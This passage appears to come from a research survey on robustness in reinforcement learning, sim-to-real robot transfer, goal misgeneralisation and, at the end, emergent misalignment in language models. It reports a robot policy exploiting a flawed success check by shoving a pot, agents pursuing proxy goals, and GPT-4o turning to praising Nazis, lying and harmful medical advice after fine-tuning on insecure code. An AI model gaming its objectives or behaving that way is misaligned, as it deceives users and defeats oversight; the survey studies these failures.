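They also prove that the standard method's loss from the mismatch is at most proportional to the largest difference between the two sets of dynamics. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is twice that of the original simulation lemma. This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that even slightly wrong dynamics can make an inferred reward fail everywhere, because here the learner acts in the same environment in which it infers the reward. The true reward depends only on the state, so a policy that reproduces the expert's state visits earns the same true return as the expert,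 even if the inferred reward is wrong. The bound does not cover using the inferred reward in a third environment.

The evidence that the robust version is better is narrower. Its general bound is looser than the standard method's, and the proof of an advantage covers only the constructed example. In tests on five grid environments, where up to 20% of the expert's moves were random, the standard method got worse as the mismatch grew. The robust method stayed closer to the ideal, though it was sometimes slightly worse than the standard method when the mismatch was small. The main comparison used whichever opponent strength had performed best. An engineer who does not know the true reward cannot choose the strength that way, and would need a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics instead.

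### Does robustness to one change carry over to another?

Deep reinforcement learning methods rarely compute an exact worst case. They train with a learned opponent, noisy inputs or varied physics, so their robustness has to be tested by experiment. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark with more than 60 tasks, lets researchers disturb a policy's observations, actions, rewards and environment. Wibowo and colleagues compiled some of its results for PPO on the half-cheetah task. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the observations cut the return from 5,751 to 901, a loss of 84%. Adding noise of the same size to the actions cut it to 3,790, a loss of 34%.

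PPO reached a higher return, 6,812, when the same noise was added to the reward during training. The noise averages to zero, so the expected reward was still correct, and the result does not mean that PPO tolerates a wrong objective.

An agent can also perform better under random noise than in the worst case. In another *Robust Gymnasium* experiment, PPO's performance fell further when a language model chose the errors in a simulated ant's observations than when the errors were random and from a similar range.

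The June 2026 taxonomy by Wibowo and colleagues gives clearer evidence on whether robustness carries over. They reanalysed tests of policies that control a simulated hand from camera images. The table shows approximate losses for two methods under the harsher version of each change.

| Change | Loss with SGQN | Loss with PIE-G |
|---|---|---|
| Colours and textures | 64% | 30% |
| Moving backgrounds and lights | 64% | 35% |
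| Camera position and angle | 43% | 81% |

A developer who tested only colours and backgrounds would choose PIE-G, which does much worse when the camera moves. Robustness may not carry over even between changes to the same part of the system. Wibowo and colleagues class changes in weather and road layout as changes to the starting state, but in driving tests a method called SVEA scored 8% above its training level in mildly different weather and 96% below it on new road layouts.

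The ranking also varies when the system continues learning after the change. In a grid world that changed after 250 episodes, Wibowo and colleagues scored adaptation from 0 to 1 based on performance and speed of recovery. When obstacles began to move, DQN, a method that learns action values from stored experience, scored 0.837 and PPO scored 0.386. When the agent's view shifted by one cell in each direction, PPO scored 0.733 and DQN scored 0.530. Each score averages only five runs, and some results varied widely between runs. The agents also received the true reward throughout, unlike a deployed system with an inferred reward.

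*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tests 14 robust and six standard methods on 220 versions of the standard control tasks. It also tests other methods and conditions separately, bringing the total to 273 conditions. Scores run roughly from 0 for a random or failing policy to 100 for a strong one. On average, robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels of change and by 5.1 at the most severe, where both groups scored lower.

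On the main locomotion tasks, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10% and the most severe by 40%. One of the robust methods had trained on variations of up to 10%, so the three harsher levels were outside its training range. The narrowing lead is consistent with protection weakening outside a method's training range, though some protection remains there.

Part of the lead comes from better underlying algorithms. Chen and colleagues also compared robust methods with their own non-robust versions, where these existed.

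| Type of robust method | Lead over the average standard method | Gain over its own non-robust version |
|---|---|---|
| Online, modified learning | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| Online, disturbed environments | +9.6 | +6.6 |
| Offline, modified learning | +2.9 | +3.8 |
| Offline, modified data | +7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generated futures | +9.8 | +2.5 |

Online methods interact with the environment during training, while offline methods learn from a fixed dataset. Each gain in the last column is based on one to three methods. Even the online gains may be somewhat inflated, because two of the methods trained for about 5 million steps, while their standard counterpart trained for 2 million.

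Some robustness carried over to other kinds of change. A method designed to resist false observations also did best when its actions were disturbed, and one trained on varied physics also did best with delayed actions. But the kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it performed best. When several changes occurred together, the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half of their normal scores.

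Chen and colleagues found that the size of a change was a poor guide to its effect. They tested a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% when the images were blurred. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much as blurring did but had almost no effect on performance.

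In another test, a simulated arm had to open a drawer under physical conditions outside the training range. Two methods succeeded in 99.6% of attempts. The first had trained without a limit on joint strain and exceeded the permitted strain every time. The second had trained with that limit and stayed within it in 84% of attempts.

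## Evidence from moving robots from simulation to the real world

The simulated arm that exceeded its strain limit on every attempt damaged nothing, but a real arm might have broken. Engineers train many robot policies in simulation because practice is fast and mistakes are harmless. When they move a policy to hardware, the task stays the same but the dynamics and sensor readings change, and they can measure success in both settings. The move is therefore a natural test of whether small changes are safe and structural ones are not.

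### What a simulator gets wrong

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap. For a policy π with expected return J(π), the performance gap is

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap, because a policy may tolerate the differences.

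Some errors are wrong values for things the simulator includes, such as an object's mass, the friction of a surface or the delay before a motor responds. Others arise because the simulator leaves out or simplifies physical effects, such as wear on parts, and no choice of values can fix these. Most simulators treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend under load. They also simplify contact between surfaces and rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops during sudden acceleration, so the motors deliver less torque than in simulation.

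This division only partly matches the one between small and structural changes. A link's slight flexibility may be missing from the simulator yet barely alter the robot's motion, while one wrong mass can ruin a task. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) ran matching episodes in simulation and on a real arm. GR00T N1.7, a robot foundation model (a large policy pretrained on many tasks), put an object into a bin in all nine simulated episodes but in only three of nine real ones. Such failures happened mainly because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one and moved too easily.

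Every policy in that benchmark did better in simulation than in the real world, by 9 to 31 percentage points. By contrast, in *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs real scenes in simulation, success rates were usually 7 to 14 points lower in the simulator than on the robot. The simulator still ranked the three types of policy correctly, so engineers could have used it to choose between them but not to predict how often each would succeed.

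### Training on many simulators at once

The standard remedy for inaccurate simulator parameters is domain randomisation, which trains one policy on many versions of the simulator. In an early example, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used it to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table.

The researchers gave each of 95 uncertain quantities a range. The mass of each arm link, for example, could be anything from a quarter to four times its default. At the start of each simulated attempt, the algorithm drew a random value for every quantity. Most values stayed fixed until the attempt ended, but the sensor noise and the interval between actions varied at every step. The algorithm updated the policy to raise its average reward across all these draws, whereas robust planning maximises the worst case. The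 best policy had a memory, which let it estimate from the puck's response how heavy or slippery the puck was. Its training took roughly eight hours and covered about 100 million steps, equivalent to 46 days of robot time. They then ran it on the real arm without further training.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
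| Randomised, sees the last eight steps | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised, sees only the present | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomised, sees only the present | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The simulated tests used random dynamics too, which is why the last policy did poorly even there.

To find out which quantities mattered, Peng and colleagues repeated the training, holding one fixed each time. Success on the real robot fell from 89% to 64% with fixed link masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed interval between actions, and 25% without sensor noise. Timing and sensor noise therefore mattered more than the weight of the arm, although each figure comes from fewer than 30 trials.

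The researchers also attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, and the policy with memory still succeeded 91% of the time. No simulated puck had a packet underneath, so this structure was missing from the simulation. But one of the packet's main effects was to reduce friction, and the policy had been trained on a wide range of friction values.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated the choice of randomization ranges. Their method starts with a single simulated environment and widens the ranges as the policy improves. They measured transfer on an easier task than the cube, in which the hand turns a block to one requested orientation after another until it drops the block, runs out of time or reaches 50 successes.

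| Randomisation in training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, narrow | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, wide | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, widest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policy with hand-chosen ranges and the one with wide automatic ranges trained for the same time and scored almost equally in simulation, but the second did five times better on the real hand. (The policy in the last row also trained at a larger scale, so the wider ranges may not account for all of its advantage.)

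The same work contains the most direct evidence about modest hardware changes. A policy that had averaged 18.8 successes in an earlier project averaged 4.0 when the team ran it again on the current hand. Between the two tests, the team had extended the rubber on the fingertips, rerouted cables, enlarged a wrist pulley and retuned the motors' torque limits. None of these changes obviously gave the hand a new action or a new place to reach. The policy was identical, so the hand or the equipment around it presumably caused the drop. The team did not test each modification separately, and ten trials per average leave a wide margin of error. Still, the result is evidence that non-structural changes also deserve a new test.

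Newer methods have narrowed the gap on some tasks. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compared three kinds of randomisation on picking up and placing objects. Success fell from 93.2% in simulation to 71.5% on the robot with ordinary randomisation, from 94.1% to 78.2% with automatic randomisation, and from 96.8% to 92.3% when a foundation model guided the choice of ranges. In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulate about ten randomised versions of an object side by side in each attempt, instead of one, so the policy learns actions that suit several possible outcomes. Their robot learned to catch objects without any real-world training.

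The benefit of wider ranges can level off. In *AffordSim* (2026), the robot foundation model π0.5 had to put a banana on a plate. When the training data always showed the banana in the same position, the model succeeded in one of ten real attempts. Varying the position within 10 cm, with the same number of demonstrations, raised this to three. A 20 cm window with more demonstrations gave five successes, and a 30 cm window with still more demonstrations gave four. With only ten attempts each, the difference between five and four could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement beyond 20 cm.

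### A throwing arm and its motors

Randomisation helps when the real robot behaves like some version of the simulator. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) mounted an arm on a four-legged robot and rewarded it for throwing a ball as far as possible. No version of the simulator matched this robot, because the arm's joints use harmonic drives, a type of gearing with nonlinear friction and lag that standard simulators do not reproduce.

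A reward for distance makes this error worse because it favours fast, forceful movements, and a policy can throw farther in simulation by using torque that the real motors cannot deliver. Engineers often avoid the problem by rewarding the robot for following a reference motion. This keeps the policy close to movements the designer has chosen, but may rule out the best throw.

Fey and colleagues corrected the simulator instead. They sent square waves, sine waves and random torque commands to the real joints and recorded the movements. They then put the simulated arm in the same states and applied the same commands. They trained a small neural network to add a correcting torque every 5 milliseconds so that the simulated joints followed the recordings. The network's only input was the last 100 milliseconds of each joint's position and velocity errors, which kept it from fitting unrelated features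 of the recordings and avoided the need for torque sensors.

Researchers tested the correction by training throwing policies in six versions of the simulator and running each policy on a real arm fixed to a base. The policy from the unmodified simulator moved erratically and failed to throw the ball. Randomising the friction, controller gains and motor inertia did not fix the instability, even when the policy could estimate the dynamics as it moved. Random friction values probably did not help because no single value makes a simple joint behave like a harmonic drive. Two simpler motor models led to promising throws in simulation, but these transferred less well to the real arm. The learned correction gave the longest real throws and the smallest gap between simulation and reality.

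On the complete robot, the policy threw a 100-gram ball about 20 metres, slightly further than in simulation. During development, however, violent movements broke two of the arm's links and bent a third. The reward ignored stress, which was adequate in simulation because simulated links cannot break. The real arm could break, and the reward did not penalise this new state. The team reinforced the arm and left limits on structural stress to future work.

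### Failures of skill and failures of objective

A low success rate on hardware does not distinguish failures of skill from failures of objective. A robot that drops a ball while trying to throw it lacks skill. If it instead breaks its own arm to throw the ball a metre farther, the failure is in its objective, because the behaviour earns a high reward but goes against what people want.

In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded both kinds of failure. A two-armed robot had to lift a can and place it beside a pot. The simulation's success check covered only the final positions of the can and pot. When the can was on the left, the policy sometimes used the wrong arm and hit the pot, which the simulated contact sent unrealistically far. If the pot stopped next to the can, the attempt counted as a success.

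They compared three ways of training the policy and gave each result 25 trials on a real robot.

| Reward or bonus in training | Can placed properly | Pot shoved to the can | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success check only | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Success check, plus a term based on the policy's own uncertainty | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Success check, plus a score for not hitting other objects | 6 | 0 | 19 |

Most real attempts ended in neither outcome. The real pot moved much less when struck, because real contact differs from simulated contact and the motors had safety limits. Some of the failures in the last column may therefore be shoves that fell short. An engineer who saw only a failed attempt might attribute it to a lack of skill and order more training in the same simulator, which could strengthen the habit of shoving.

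The shortcut depended on both the flawed success check and the unrealistic contact in simulation. If the check had required the robot to lift the can, the robot would have gained nothing from unrealistic contact. If contact had been realistic, shoving the pot would have succeeded less often, and the flaw in the check might never have shown. Adding the score for clean movement nearly eliminated the shortcut in simulation, keeping the rate of shoving between 0.6% and 1.3% across five training runs. With the uncertainty term, the rate reached 20% in one run.

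A policy can also exploit a simulator that makes accurate predictions. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines neural networks that learned to predict the movements of a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, from 10,000 rows of recorded data. The networks were accurate on recordings held back from training, but none of the rows recorded a fall. In simulators built from a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. Policies trained in these simulators fell in all 80 test episodes outside them. Their imagined states and commands had drifted 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original developers' policy.

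These were failures of skill, since nobody wanted the robot to fall and the policy gained nothing from falling outside the simulator. McKinney and colleagues found a similar cause in reward models, which were unreliable about bad behaviour when their data came from good behaviour. Dann and colleagues argue that a simulator should give the right value to every policy that training might produce. A simulator that ignores static on a background television predicts the scene badly but may value every policy correctly. The ANYmal simulators had the opposite fault, because they predicted well but gave some policies the wrong value.

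### Which variations degrade robot foundation models

Robot foundation models usually learn by imitating demonstrations, so they need not have been trained in a faulty simulator. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) tests how well 17 recent policies handle 42 kinds of change to household-style tasks. Twenty-two are in place before the robot starts, and the other 20 happen while it works. All the tests run in simulation, and none varies mass or friction, so the benchmark covers sensing, timing and layout more than physics.

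The policies succeeded between 63.8% and 98.5% of the time under normal conditions. The figures below average the published results over all 17 policies for some of the changes made before the start.

| Change | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| Instruction reworded | 87% |
| Surface texture of the table replaced | 87% |
| Target object moved or turned | 39% |
| Height of a support or container changed | 20% |
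| Camera moved or turned | 19% |
| Path partly blocked, with another route open | 18% |
| Two objects swapped | 11% |
| Delay added or control timing altered | 10% |

Timing changes did the most damage, which fits the puck experiment from nine years earlier. Fifteen of the 17 policies succeeded at most 5% of the time, while the other two had success rates of 72% and 87%. A delay looks like a small adjustment because it is a single number, but it also changes what the robot observes, since each image now shows where things were a moment ago. It would therefore count as a structural change under the hypothesis.

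Swapping two objects breaks the correlation between each object and its usual place but leaves the objects, actions and instruction unchanged, and success still fell to 11%. In the same benchmark, policies also reached for the familiar spot after the target had been moved or removed. When given meaningless tokens instead of the instruction, they followed nearly the same path as before. This makes the 87% success rate with reworded instructions less reassuring, because rewording does not affect a policy that ignores its instructions.

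According to the paper, such behaviour does not prove memorisation. It is also hard to tell whether the failure is one of skill or of objective. A policy that reaches for an empty spot may be unable to find the object, or it may have learned to go to that spot regardless of what is there.

Training on the changes helped with some much more than others. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on eight tasks that included some of these changes, with ten demonstrations per task, and then tested it on other tasks. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with obstacles in the way, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a moved camera. A new obstacle is a structural change when it removes a route, yet a modest amount of relevant training almost solved the problem.

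Some combined changes lowered scores much more than either change did alone. Five policies scored 70% to 88% when the way an object fits into its container changed, and 87% to 99% when the object's colour changed. When both changed, all five scored between 9% and 13%. There were eight test tasks, so a policy that succeeded at only one would score 12.5%. Such similar scores suggest that the combination may have made seven of the tasks almost impossible, rather than exposing the same weakness in five different policies.

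### What carries over to inferred rewards

Engineers wrote the rewards for the puck and the throwing arm by hand. The puck's reward depended on whether the puck was within 7 cm of the target. These experiments show whether a policy trained for a known reward still works on hardware. They provide little evidence about whether a reward inferred from people would still rank outcomes correctly there, or would be safe to optimise again.

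The results on sensing also apply to rewards computed from camera images. Akkaya and colleagues trained a network on simulated images to estimate the orientation of a Rubik's cube. Without randomisation, its error was about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. A reward network trained only on simulated images could misjudge real scenes just as badly.

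*Prism-GRPO* includes one learned signal of this kind. In a separate simulated pot-lifting task, Deng and colleagues used a vision-language model to detect collisions instead of measuring contact forces. Training still improved, though less than with the other collision measures, and the model's detections did not fully match the true contacts. The real-hardware trials used policies trained with measured forces, so they do not test the learned signal.

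Engineers can also train a reward model in simulation, freeze it and use it to plan on a real robot, using real data to correct only the dynamics model. This tests whether the reward model works with real sensors. But if the reward model was trained on a reward that engineers wrote into the simulator, the experiment doesn't test inferring rewards from people.

The helicopter in Arora and Doshi's survey comes closer, because its reward came from an expert pilot's flying. But the pilot flew the same kind of machine, so the reward did not have to work on a different body. A stricter test would be a hardware version of the disabled ant, in which engineers infer a reward from people operating one robot and then use that reward to train a policy on a robot with different limbs.

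## Goals that match in training and separate in deployment

A policy trained on exactly the right reward can still learn the wrong goal. If a proxy goal leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in almost every training situation, the reward does little to favour one over the other. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the setting changes and the policy keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the proxy. A similar ambiguity affects rewards inferred from experts, but here the engineers know the reward and cannot tell which goal the policy has learned.

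### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022; early version 2021). The best known uses CoinRun, a platform video game. The agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The researchers trained it on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. When they moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

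The 100,000 training levels varied a great deal, but reaching the coin always meant reaching the end. The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. Because an agent can hit the coin by accident, they also measured how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end touched a visible coin slightly more often than this, so it had not learned to ignore coins completely.

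A little variation in training does not always help. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. They then repeated the training with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around that corner, and made the region larger each time. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

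### Why a rare level counts for so little

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why rare exceptions may fail to correct a proxy goal. The paper calls each possible layout a level. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training there never penalizes optimal pursuit of the proxy. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy performs badly on the true goal. For example, if a mouse is meant to find cheese but may have learned to go to the top left corner, a maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, and most other mazes are distinguishing.

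Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share in deployment. Suppose α is 1% and reaching the cheese is worth 1 in every maze. Compare three policies:

| Policy | Average return in training | Largest regret in any maze |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese by the best route | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, but loses 2% to detours in every maze | 0.98 | 0.02 |

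The corner-seeking mouse has a higher average return than the clumsy mouse with the right goal, but its largest regret is also higher. One maze where it ignores the cheese is enough to make its largest regret 1, however rare such mazes are.

The paper's first theorem generalises this example. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the proxy perfectly in deployment and so lose more than βC of the true return, where a proxy-optimal policy can lose more than C in each distinguishing level. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether it occurs depends on which goal the network and the algorithm learn more easily.

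The second theorem concerns training that minimises the largest regret. A policy within ε of the best achievable result loses at most ε under any mix of levels, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. This holds because the mouse sees the whole maze, so some policy has no regret in any maze, and a policy within ε of that one has a regret of at most ε in every maze. If the policy cannot see everything relevant, even the best one may have some regret, and the guarantee is weaker.

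Robust planning usually maximises worst-case return instead, but this fails here because walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese, and every policy then scores zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose the levels with the lowest return, about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable under most training mixes. The mouse learned so little that it did badly even with the cheese in the corner. An unsolvable maze has no regret, because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that maximises regret would not favour it.

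### Searching for the levels with the most regret

No practical algorithm minimises the largest regret exactly, so the researchers tested approximations in three games. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy is the corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, which is the proxy. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that still collects every key wastes time.

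Domain randomisation here draws training levels at random from a fixed mix. The alternatives, prioritised level replay (PLR) and ACCEL, each keep a store of 4,096 levels. PLR draws new levels from the same mix, estimates the policy's regret on each, and keeps and trains on those with the highest regret. ACCEL also makes edited copies of stored levels, for example by moving a wall. In the main experiments these edits never moved the cheese, so they could produce more distinguishing levels only from ones already in the store.

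Both methods require an estimate of the best possible return in a level. The practical estimate is the highest return the policy has achieved there. To see how the methods would perform with a better estimate, the researchers also calculated the exact maximum with a shortest-path algorithm.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish |
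| PLR, estimated regret | Better than randomisation in the two cheese games, but generally the weakest regret-based method |
| ACCEL, estimated regret | Succeeded at 1% in Cheese in the Corner, but did worse than randomisation in Keys and Chests |
| ACCEL, exact regret | Robust in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to 0.001% |

The settings for Cheese in the Corner imply that a training run with domain randomisation draws roughly 1.6 million mazes. When 1% of those mazes had the cheese outside the corner, the mouse trained on about 16,000 of them and still learned to go to the corner. At 0.001%, it would train on about 16, which makes ACCEL's success with exact regret more impressive.

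More training is a poor substitute for more distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish, when distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of training, domain randomisation gradually corrected the goal after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. Making the proxy less conspicuous helped. The mouse's input normally gave the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When it gave the dish's position only once, every method was fairly robust even at small shares.

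The poor result in Keys and Chests comes from the regret estimate. If the policy has never scored well in a level, its best past return there is low, so the estimated regret is low and the level looks solved. This is a problem in Keys and Chests because a mouse is unlikely to find the right order for several keys and chests by chance, though it may stumble on a piece of cheese. ACCEL then uses its extra flexibility on the wrong levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also finds current estimates inadequate for identifying the hardest levels. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites evidence that they become noisy when rewards are rare, as in driving, and suggests choosing levels by learnability instead, which usually means preferring levels that the policy solves some of the time. That may miss the same cases,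 since a policy that fully ignores the cheese solves almost none of the levels that would correct it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that engineers can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on those levels. Both assumptions matter outside a game. When no training level was distinguishing, only a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese prevented misgeneralisation. The second assumption is harder to meet with an inferred reward, and minimising regret under an inferred reward would train the policy to follow that reward's errors on rare levels as well.

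### When the odds reverse

A shortcut can also depend on how often something is true. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (Galozy, 2026) compares policies in a gridworld where the reward is in one of two places. A probing policy makes a detour to find out which and acts on what it finds, while a shortcut policy always goes to the place that was originally more likely. When that place was correct 90% of the time, the shortcut policy earned a high return. Galozy then lowered this to 10% without retraining either policy. The shortcut policy's return fell sharply, while the probing policy's remained stable across the 300 episodes.

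Galozy measures the difference by placing the agent in the same spot after each of the two possible findings and comparing its action probabilities. The absolute differences sum to 0 for the shortcut policy, which acts the same either way, and to 2 for the probing policy. If the sum is 0, the probabilities of the two correct actions add up to at most 1, so at least one is at most 1/2. If a wrong action loses at least Δ, the policy loses at least Δ/2 under the worst odds, however well it does under the usual ones.

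Further training can turn the robust kind of policy into something closer to a shortcut. In a second task, the agent saw a signal at the start, dealt with distractions, and then had to choose the action that matched the signal. Galozy trained agents with both signals equally likely until the measure exceeded 1.90, then continued training with one signal more common. The measure ended at 1.94 when the odds were 60 to 40, but fell to 1.37 on average over ten runs when they were 98 to 2. Return under the skewed odds stayed close to the best possible, while return under reversed odds fell. Networks with four times as many hidden units lost about as much.

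Even when the reward is correct, re-optimising a model on cases common in one deployment can weaken behaviour that the next deployment needs, and this loss barely shows in the average score.

### How large a change is a moved coin?

Moving the cheese in a 13-by-13 maze changes two of the 169 squares. The walls, the available moves, the results of each move and the reward all stay the same. The edit is about as small as possible by number of squares, but it is a structural change because it breaks the correlation between the cheese and the corner.

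The change looks very large when measured by total variation. If the cheese is always in the corner in training and almost never in deployment, the total variation distance between the two distributions of mazes is close to 1, the maximum. But this distance does not predict the outcome either. In CoinRun, placing 2% of training coins at random greatly reduced misgeneralisation, although it reduces the distance between training and deployment only from about 1 to about 0.98. Neither measure accounts for how many training levels distinguish the two goals, or how strongly the training method weights those levels.

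Small changes are still safe in the sense that an unchanged policy's average loss grows gradually with the share of unfamiliar cases, as the hypothesis predicts. If the share of distinguishing mazes in deployment rises from 1% to 2%, a corner-seeking mouse loses only another 0.01 of average return. Galozy's shortcut policy likewise goes to the wrong place more often only as fast as the odds change. But the loss in each unfamiliar case may be total. The carpet-seeking parcel robot could therefore do well where one carpeted corridor in a hundred is crowded and badly where most of them are.

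The true reward stays valid throughout. Mice trained only on distinguishing levels did well on them, so re-optimising with the true reward works. But in Keys and Chests, mice trained this way did worse on the original kind of level, which had few keys and many chests and which they had never seen.

### Is this ordinary distribution shift?

Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, and Langosco and colleagues treat goal misgeneralisation as one form of this failure under distribution shift. They argue that it deserves its own name because a policy that has lost its skills can do harm only by accident, whereas one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal may reach far worse states. The distinction is useful only if someone can measure whether a policy has lost its skills or is pursuing the wrong goal.

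Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether the mice had learned the game and whether they were pursuing the proxy goal. Mice that did badly on distinguishing levels still did well on non-distinguishing ones, so they had learned the game. The researchers then scored the same mice on distinguishing levels by the proxy goal, which they had never used as a reward. The proxy return was high where the true return was low, whereas a confused mouse would have reached neither the cheese nor the corner. The evidence is less direct in Keys and Chests, where the proxy score was the average number of keys the mouse was carrying.

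Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether a path is better explained by an agent heading for a particular square, with occasional random moves, or by a "device" that follows a fixed rule based on what is in front of it. They applied the test to paths in a 20-by-20 grid. When a path led efficiently to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the probability that it came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999. When a path wandered at random until it crossed a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The test separated the two failures, but the researchers had constructed the paths themselves and already knew the answers. It also quickly becomes impractical in large environments. The definition of misgeneralisation also requires a low reward, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally specify how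 low.

Another of their experiments partly supports the sceptic. They replaced the wall at the end of a CoinRun level with one that the agent could pass through, and the agent kept moving right in all 114 tests. But the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. The policy had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "reach the wall", so no single goal describes the whole network. "Move right" is best understood as a summary of behaviour that successfully predicts what the agent does, which is enough to separate the two kinds of failure. The household-robot policies that reached for an object's old position could be tested similarly, by scoring how reliably they reach that position.

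*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that such behaviour is orderly. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in small mazes, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including shapes and a colour that no agent had seen in training. They scored each object using an agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The predictions would have been much less accurate if the agents had simply been confused.

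It is harder to predict across experiments which feature becomes the goal. Brown and Young found that their agents followed shape more than colour, and they attribute this to the type of network. Langosco and colleagues used a similar type of network, but their agent followed colour more than shape. After training on yellow lines, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

The order of training also affected what the agents valued. They remained somewhat attracted to features of the first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents developed a much weaker preference for the second goal's new feature. Brown and Young built a small model of this process, with 57 constants shared by a larger set of 298 agents. They fitted it only to agents trained on a single goal, but it also predicted the preferences of agents trained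 on two. They used one network design and one random seed per agent, so it is unknown how far these patterns extend beyond small mazes.

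## Language models: small updates with broad effects, and the move from chat to agents

Developers change language models in two ways that roughly match the small and structural changes in the hypothesis. They may fine-tune a model, training it a little further on new examples, and expect its other behaviour to stay the same. Or they may leave the model unchanged and give it a different job, for instance by giving a chat assistant access to email, files and a command line. Since 2025, researchers have found that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can alter a model's behaviour on many unrelated subjects. They have also found cases where safety training worked in chat but only partly in agents, which act through tools over many steps.

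### Six thousand examples of insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, on 6,000 requests for Python code. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's group named this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) put the original rate of misaligned answers at 20%, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

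Betley's group also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but reworded the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second control is more informative because it changed only the apparent reason for the insecure code.

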